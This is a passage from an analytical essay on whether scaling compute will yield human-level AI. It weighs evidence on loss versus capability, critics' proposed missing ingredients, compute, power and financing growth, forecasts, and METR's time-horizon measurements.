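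Kaplan makes this case for Anthropic by comparing pairs of models such as GPT-4.5 and o3. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) highlights the clearest pair in his figures. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The bigger GPT-4.5 has a lower loss and scores ten points above GPT-4o, so better prediction did improve ability. Reasoning training added fifteen points for o1 and twenty-two for o3, with almost no change in loss.

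This doesn't refute the second premise, that falling loss brings ability, because the premise is compatible with other sources of ability. Refuting it would require a large fall in loss with no gain in ability, and GPT-4.5 doesn't show that. Kaplan thinks loss is a good predictor of a model's strength immediately after pre-training. He objects to using it as a speed limit, since developers could make the figure look worse without weakening the model, or switch their effort to reinforcement learning.

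Ivanov tried to estimate the share of progress that loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on Epoch's index from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss. Nobody knows whether this holds for the leading closed models. The estimate also depends on a point representing the same amount of progress at the bottom of the index as at the top.

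Some of the mismatch between loss and ability comes from how loss is calculated. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it picks correctly on all ten, and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer 95% on eight questions and 45% on the other two, so it gets two wrong, yet its loss is only 0.20. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result: if a compact model of the kind behind GPT-3 predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the same model predicts wrongly. Ability can still rise as loss falls across large changes in scale, but small differences in loss are poor evidence about which of two models is better.

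### Proposed missing ingredients

The third premise, that no new basic idea is needed, has well-known opponents, and they don't agree on what is missing.

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever described a return to an age of research and argued that models generalise dramatically worse than people. They need vast amounts of practice to do well on a test, then struggle with closely related ordinary work. Proponents of scaling reply that broader training fixes this, as it did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Pre-training improved quickly the following year, which fits badly with the idea that scaling was nearly exhausted. But if gw is right, much of the improvement came from accumulated research, which is close to what Sutskever predicted, although gw describes many mundane improvements and no new principle of learning.

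Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, has argued for years that text prediction is the wrong foundation for general ability. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems built around a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms rather than in full detail. He has also argued in talks that a model writing one token at a time must go wrong over long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 500-token answer has a 0.99^500 chance of being right, which is under 1%.

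That calculation is the same as the one in the table above. It assumes that errors are final, so it fails if a model can notice a mistake and go back to correct it. Reasoning models do this, and their long, computer-checkable proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that errors inevitably ruin long outputs. The argument about world models is harder to dismiss. Branwen answers that human writing already contains logic, causality and the permanence of objects, so a good enough predictor has to learn them. Success in mathematics is weak evidence for this because mathematics is already symbolic. Handling tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a better test.

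Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gap is that models don't learn on the job. Branwen forecast in 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that continual learning would simply happen once developers kept training large models on new data as it came in. In a 2025 note, he says that research still strongly supports this but that nobody uses it in practice. The ability may be available but unused, perhaps because of cost or the risk that a model changes in untested ways, or the research results may not hold up in real work. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki said in December 2026 that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but don't yet drive a research programme. Months of accumulated experience should matter in that job, though he didn't say that a lack of it is what holds the models back.

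François Chollet's objection has been tested most clearly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he built a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, in which memorised skills shouldn't help. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more inference compute. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks but denied that it was human-level general intelligence, and he went on to make harder puzzles.

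In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and the released o3 have almost the same loss. Chollet was right that making the predictor bigger wasn't solving his puzzles. They were solved by reinforcement learning plus more computation at the time of answering, both of which were known general methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise credits reinforcement learning with much of the gap between the two models on Anthropic's index. The result counts against the idea that pre-training is enough, but it does little to weaken the strong scaling hypothesis, which allows other general methods. Chollet can still fairly object to the cost of the best result, because his definition of intelligence is about efficiency.

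These objections could all be partly right, and several might stem from the same missing idea. Needing too many examples could explain worse generalisation, slow learning from feedback and trouble with new puzzles. Neither the four critics nor the supporters of scaling have shown whether current methods will stop improving with scale.

### How much of the gain came from scale

If known methods did get this far, scale and better methods could both have contributed. Researchers compare the two by estimating how much extra compute would produce the same gains as the better methods.

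*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated how much of the improvement in 231 models from 2012 to 2023 came from scale and how much from new algorithms. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, but 60% to 95% of the improvement came from more compute and data, and the rest from new algorithms. The two effects are hard to separate because scale and algorithms advanced together, and the study leaves out everything after pre-training.

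A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a good part of the gain credited to algorithms depended on scale. The researchers removed popular improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent design that preceded it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

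Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this extrapolation stretches across five orders of magnitude. If it holds, much of the progress people credited to a steady stream of clever ideas came from buying more compute. But on these results, the transformer's compute saving over a recurrent network also keeps growing with the scale of training, rather than staying a fixed factor. The transformer still counts as algorithmic progress under the test used earlier, but it gets closer to being a new basic idea as scale increases.

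Much of the recent progress in pretraining may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public model recipes and datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to using 12 times more compute, and better models to using 3.7 times more. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. They also note that much of the work on models was done to stop large training runs from breaking down, not to improve efficiency, and that this work made scaling possible.

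Estimates vary widely once they include post-training. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual reduction, but for the easier task of matching what another model has already done. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes such estimates for methods like reinforcement learning, which add something new more than they reduce the compute needed for an existing process.

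The compute used to train recent models supports the same point. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's compute. Branwen's rough figure for human-level performance, 7 × 10^29 operations, is at least 7,000 times what each of these models used. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers, after 11 weeks of looking at Anthropic's data, were confident that a faster build-up of compute could not explain the company's recent speed-up. However, Anthropic had redacted much of the best evidence.

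Developers did not reach today's systems just by adding compute to the 2020 recipe, but few serious supporters meant that by "scale alone", as Amodei's 2017 list shows. The harder question is where the good data comes from. Patel and Han's gain came largely from wider collection and automatic filtering, for instance with a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model. This uses computation to produce better data, which fits the hypothesis well.

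Paying experts to write down what they know fits the strong scaling hypothesis much less well. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, has passed $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Whether this spending counts as scaling depends on how far the skills models learn this way carry over to jobs nobody built an environment for.

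Filtering also has a limit, because developers can sort a fixed stock of text only so many times. Patel and Han see no particular reason to think synthetic data will fail to extend the supply, but they didn't test this. If it fails, the main source of gains in their experiment will run out, however many chips developers buy.

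## How fast training can be scaled up

The fourth premise of the scaling view is that developers will reach the needed scale within years. Nobody knows what that scale is, but Branwen's rough figure for human-level performance, 7 × 10^29 operations, provides a point of comparison. The largest training run recorded by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to produce xAI's July 2025 model, Grok 4. Branwen's figure is about 1,400 times as large.

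### Growth rates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 10,000-fold in all. Developers' spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power that each dollar spent on chips buys grows about 1.5-fold. The supply of AI chips grows more slowly, with the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year.

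The number of years an increase takes is the logarithm of the increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If scale grows fivefold each year, a thousandfold increase takes 3 divided by 0.7, or about 4.3 years.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in leading training runs | 5× | 4.3 years |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 5.8 years |
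| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 7.5 years |

Starting from Grok 4, growth of five times a year would reach Branwen's figure in early 2030, and 2.5 times a year would reach it in mid-2033.

Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply only while each run uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. Epoch AI finds that runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year and will last about nine months by around 2027. There is little point in running them longer than that, because a developer who waits can start with newer chips and better methods and finish ahead. If runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, fivefold annual growth in training compute drops to about 3.6-fold, and a thousandfold increase takes 5.4 years.

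The fivefold figure may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, so at least one leading developer has been making progress without record-sized runs.

Algorithmic progress adds to the growth in physical compute. Researchers multiply physical compute by the gain in efficiency and call the result effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes under two years. If efficiency only doubles each year, the bottom of Epoch's range, the same increase takes three years.

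But the two factors aren't independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the efficiency gain appears only as runs get larger. If that holds, a good part of the algorithmic progress would probably stop once developers stopped adding compute.

### Chips, power and money

Completing Branwen's run in nine months would take about 100 million Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 30% of that during training. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, enough for about 10^28 operations in nine months.

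Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry has increased chip output by taking a larger share of that output. OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, roughly quadrupling each year, but was still only 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation.

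Leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total for only a few years. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Within five years they have about 80%. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production, and continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this could happen only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

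Electricity is a tighter limit on a single site than on the industry. Colossus 2 draws an estimated 950 megawatts, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the 100 million H100-equivalents in Branwen's run would draw about 63 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so by late 2030 the same computing power might need 16 gigawatts. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast by Epoch and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that by 2030 a leading run could require more than 4 gigawatts and all AI in the United States might use more than 50. Branwen's run would take about four times the forecast for a leading run and about a third of the forecast for all AI in the country. A developer could spread it over several sites,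 as some have done with smaller runs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so 16 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. That is close to the $770 billion that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects the five largest American cloud and internet companies will spend on all their data centres and other equipment in 2026. It projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. These companies can't pay for much more out of their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

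The rest has to come from lenders and shareholders, who have been generous so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Most of the chip loans carry interest of 5.75% or less because Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. But investors also lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% without that promise. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for projects costing tens of billions, but that doesn't mean one developer could raise $700 billion. Anthropic's stock market debut in November, the largest on record, raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*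 (2026). At Epoch's price, that would buy less than two gigawatts.

### Construction and lead times

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that long lead times will slow the growth of compute. A gigawatt-scale data centre, for example, takes about two years to build. Nobody knows what a much larger system would earn, so investors prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer to build than the last. Developers can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and investment on the scale of $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four or five years.

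Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between planning a project and using it. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, it would have one around 2035. Branwen's run needs most of a trillion dollars' worth of equipment, so it would face a similar delay.

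Spending in 2026 shows little sign of this. Epoch AI had projected that the big cloud companies would make $155.1 billion of capital expenditures in the first quarter, and they made $156.1 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the original argument. The Anthropic loans also count against the idea that investors wait for returns, since lenders arranged much of the money before the company's revenue rose sharply.

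Data-centre construction fits the argument better, though not perfectly. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several big sites should start to bring the size of the largest data centre back to its trend. One of these sites, Meta's Hyperion, was treated in the 2025 argument as a four- or five-year project due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, though perhaps not in its final form. So lead times do slow growth, but investors have been more patient and builders quicker than Epoch assumed. The slowest step, building new chip factories, is still to come, and we can't tell from spending in 2026 how long it will take.

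### Data

Developers may run short of text before they run short of chips. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Branwen's run would need a model with 76 trillion parameters and about 1,500 trillion tokens of text. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032. Under the same rule, that is enough text for a run of about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, or about 54 times Grok 4's compute. Training runs would reach that size in two and a half years if compute grew fivefold a year.

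The rule describes how to reach a given loss with the least compute, so running out of new text doesn't stop training. Developers can train on good text several times, add images and video, or generate synthetic data, though each option is less efficient or carries a risk that models learn less from the extra data. They can also shift compute to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks to practise on instead of more text.

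### Ord on reinforcement learning

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this last route was already becoming too expensive. He used two charts that OpenAI had published of its first reasoning model, o1, and its scores on a mathematics contest for American school students. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each problem raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute. Later charts for o3 fit the same pattern.

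Scaling up reinforcement learning still looked inexpensive because developers started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only about 9%. But xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had spent about as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. From there, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is not feasible.

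Ord also concluded that reinforcement learning made a model somewhat better at answers of a fixed length, but that most of the improvement came from teaching it to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in the case he examined. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning with every answer. If Ord is right, AI could keep improving on tests while its best work stayed expensive, and chips that might have been used for the next training run would be used to answer questions. Demand already encourages this use of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

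*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, an answer that now costs 30 times as much as an ordinary one would fall to the ordinary one's current price in about two years or less. This helps people who want last year's best performance more than those who want this year's, because the second group must still pay for the longest reasoning.

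Ord also assumed that pre-training had stalled. It had stalled at OpenAI, but within months the company's pre-training loss was falling seven times as fast as before. The slope in his charts also comes mostly from one company's results on one kind of mathematics, using the methods of 2024 and 2025. Amodei's remark that scores rise with the logarithm of training time is compatible with those charts. The dispute is over how steep the line is, and better methods or a wider range of practice tasks could make it steeper. Developers can also train a new model on the answers an older one reached through long reasoning, so that the new model needs less reasoning.

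The best score on Epoch's capabilities index has kept rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, with no sign of the slowdown that Ord's essay might have suggested. This doesn't refute him, because the index doesn't measure what each answer costs. Simply enlarging reinforcement learning does seem to be no longer cheap, as he argued, but there seems to have been more left to scale than he thought.

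### From compute to a date

Forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive from how much compute such a system needs, how fast the supply of compute grows and how quickly better methods reduce the need. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra used several estimates of the compute required, each based on something in biology. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest counts the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

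For each future year, Cotra then estimated the price of computing, the efficiency of the methods and the most anyone would spend on a single run, and calculated the probability that the largest affordable run would be enough. That probability passed 50% in around 2050. Two years after making this estimate, Cotra moved the date to about 2040.

Cotra's method has held up better than its inputs. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for training every two or three years, but a later estimate for pre-training was about eight months. Her lowest anchor, the computation a human brain does while growing up, has held up worst. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much, and the model still couldn't do most skilled work. This suggests that brains learn far more efficiently than current models, or that the comparison was never a good one.

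In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, rather than by comparison with biology. He estimated that more compute contributed about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms another half, with further gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason at length or use tools. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to that from a preschooler to a clever high-school student, and wrote that a similar jump by the end of 2027 could plausibly produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job.

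Aschenbrenner expected a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents drawing about a gigawatt in 2026, and Colossus 2 is slightly ahead of that. His next step, ten million H100-equivalents and ten gigawatts in about 2028, looks likely to come late, since Hyperion, the largest site Epoch expects by early 2028, is smaller. He also underestimated the contribution of better methods if McCandlish's account of the Claude models is typical, because those models advanced the state of the art with far less compute than the biggest clusters could supply.

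A deeper problem with counting orders of magnitude is that the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Grok 4 appeared five years after GPT-3. If algorithms had become ten times more efficient in each of those years, Grok 4's effective compute in 2020 terms would be 5 × 10^31 operations, about 70 times what Branwen thought human-level performance needed. If the compute needed had instead halved every eight months, it would be about 9 × 10^28, an eighth of his estimate. Depending on which of these published rates is used, the industry either passed Branwen's threshold well before Grok 4 or hasn't reached it yet. A forecaster can use this method to get almost any date between the recent past and the mid-2030s without making an obvious mistake.

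The heads of the laboratories give much narrower ranges. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is at least as demanding as human-level general capability. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding standard, "minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported that Legg called the 65% estimate provisional.

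Neither forecast leaves time for a thousandfold increase in compute. In two to three years, training runs would grow by 25 to 125 times at the fivefold yearly rate, or by 6 to 16 times if they kept pace with chip sales. Legg's deadline is 13 months away, and no data centre much larger than Colossus 2 will open before the second half of 2027. Both men must therefore think that human-level capability needs far less compute than Branwen guessed, or that better methods will provide most of the remaining improvement. They have seen unreleased models, which may give them good reason to think this, but they also run a laboratory that benefits when people believe them. AI systems that speed up research could help meet these dates, but a forecast that relies on such systems is not based on compute alone.

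### Deliberate delay

Developers might also choose to train more slowly than their chips allow. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

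The six-week delay matters much less for when powerful AI arrives. At fivefold annual growth, training compute rises by about 20% in six weeks. Even that probably overstates the setback, because Anthropic's rivals keep training, its new chips keep arriving, and its researchers can continue smaller experiments in the meantime. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

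A law could slow scaling much more. Amodei also called for rules that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, though he thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years. Under such an agreement, training might not reach the needed scale for a decade or more, even with the chips, power and money in place.

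## Uneven capability and unreliable performance

More compute supports the scaling view only if it makes models better at nearly everything. Supporters of the deployment-gap view reply that today's models perform unevenly, which can mean three things. A model may be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. It may get the same task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Or it may do well where a program can check the result and badly where assessing it takes judgement.

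Suppose a small building firm uses an AI system in its office. The system is uneven if it prepares tax returns well but can't read a floor plan, and unreliable if it gets the same return right only nine times out of ten. It has trouble with open-ended work if it calculates the tax correctly but gives poor advice on whether to buy a second van. The firm can work around unevenness by giving the system only the tasks it does well, and it can reduce errors by checking the returns. Both remedies work less well for the van decision, because the owner may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

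Uneven and unreliable performance can produce the same average score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on GPT-5 did on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It succeeded about half the time overall, but its chance of success varied by task. METR normally gives an agent six attempts per task, and if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. If the agent failed half its attempts on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of all its failures came from tasks it never solved, where running it again would not have helped.

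### The arithmetic of long tasks

Unreliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. The same formula applies to the tokens of an answer.

| Steps in the job | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step | 99.99% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
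| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A model that is right 99% of the time looks almost the same as one that is right 99.9% of the time on a test of single steps, but on a 100-step job the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. So the length of job that models can finish could double every few months simply because their error rate halves each time, and someone who only asks short questions might hardly notice.

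The formula, like LeCun's argument about long outputs, is often too pessimistic because it treats every error as final. If a model that gets 99% of steps right also fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A second system can also do the checking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, notes that agents tend to overrate their own work. The researchers therefore added a critic, and results improved when this separate agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

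Errors also cluster. Suppose a model misreads the instructions on one job in ten, gets every step of that job wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate is 10% per step, so according to the formula a 100-step job would almost always fail, but nine jobs in ten succeed. Rerunning a failed job won't help if the model misreads the instructions the same way every time.

In other cases the formula overestimates the chance of success, because an early mistake makes the later steps harder. METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. As the table shows, some of that difficulty would arise even if errors were independent, because the chance of making at least one grows with the number of steps.

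### How METR measures time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It is a measure of task difficulty rather than of how long the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and precisely specified, and a program scores the result. To estimate how long most tasks take, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. These professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new contractor could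 finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

For each model, METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 80%, and it is always shorter. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in the paper that introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes b about 0.86. A model that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would then succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks.

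The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, the calculation shows why a firm that needs 99% reliability may see little use in a model with an impressive headline figure.

If a model made independent errors at a steady rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual figure was about a fifth, so success falls more gradually with task length than a steady error rate implies. A model can fail some short tasks yet complete much longer ones, as GPT-5 did.

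Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. The old tasks gave 165 days for the same period. Much of the difference came from the choice of tasks, since the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised some estimates for recent models.

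Two outside analyses tested the figures further. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, from GPT-4's horizon of about three and a half minutes to o3's of two hours, so the trend overstated their progress in that period, but this doesn't explain the growth since.

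### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026, models were solving too many of METR's tasks for it to measure their abilities precisely. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

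On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. The highest time horizon in METR's January table was 5 hours 20 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold a year and go from a working week to a working year in about 20 months.

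Models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats two of the results reported by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

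Measuring models gets harder as they improve. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by January it already had few of those left. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, since three professionals attempting a 40-hour task would put in 120 hours of skilled work for a single data point. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Open-ended tasks also need experts to score every attempt.

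Very long horizons may not have a clear meaning. METR (2026) noted in January that most human projects lasting months require collaboration, while its tasks involve none. If a model had a three-year horizon, the tests couldn't show whether it could replace a person on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the published horizons overstate what models can do at work. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

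Naam based those 26.7 hours on a reconstruction from Epoch's capabilities index, not on a METR measurement. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, which is more than ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. In METR's early tests, the 50% horizon was only about five times the 80% horizon. Agents doing real work therefore seem to fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Their success also varied widely with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. The OpenAI figures come from its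 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

### Paid freelance projects

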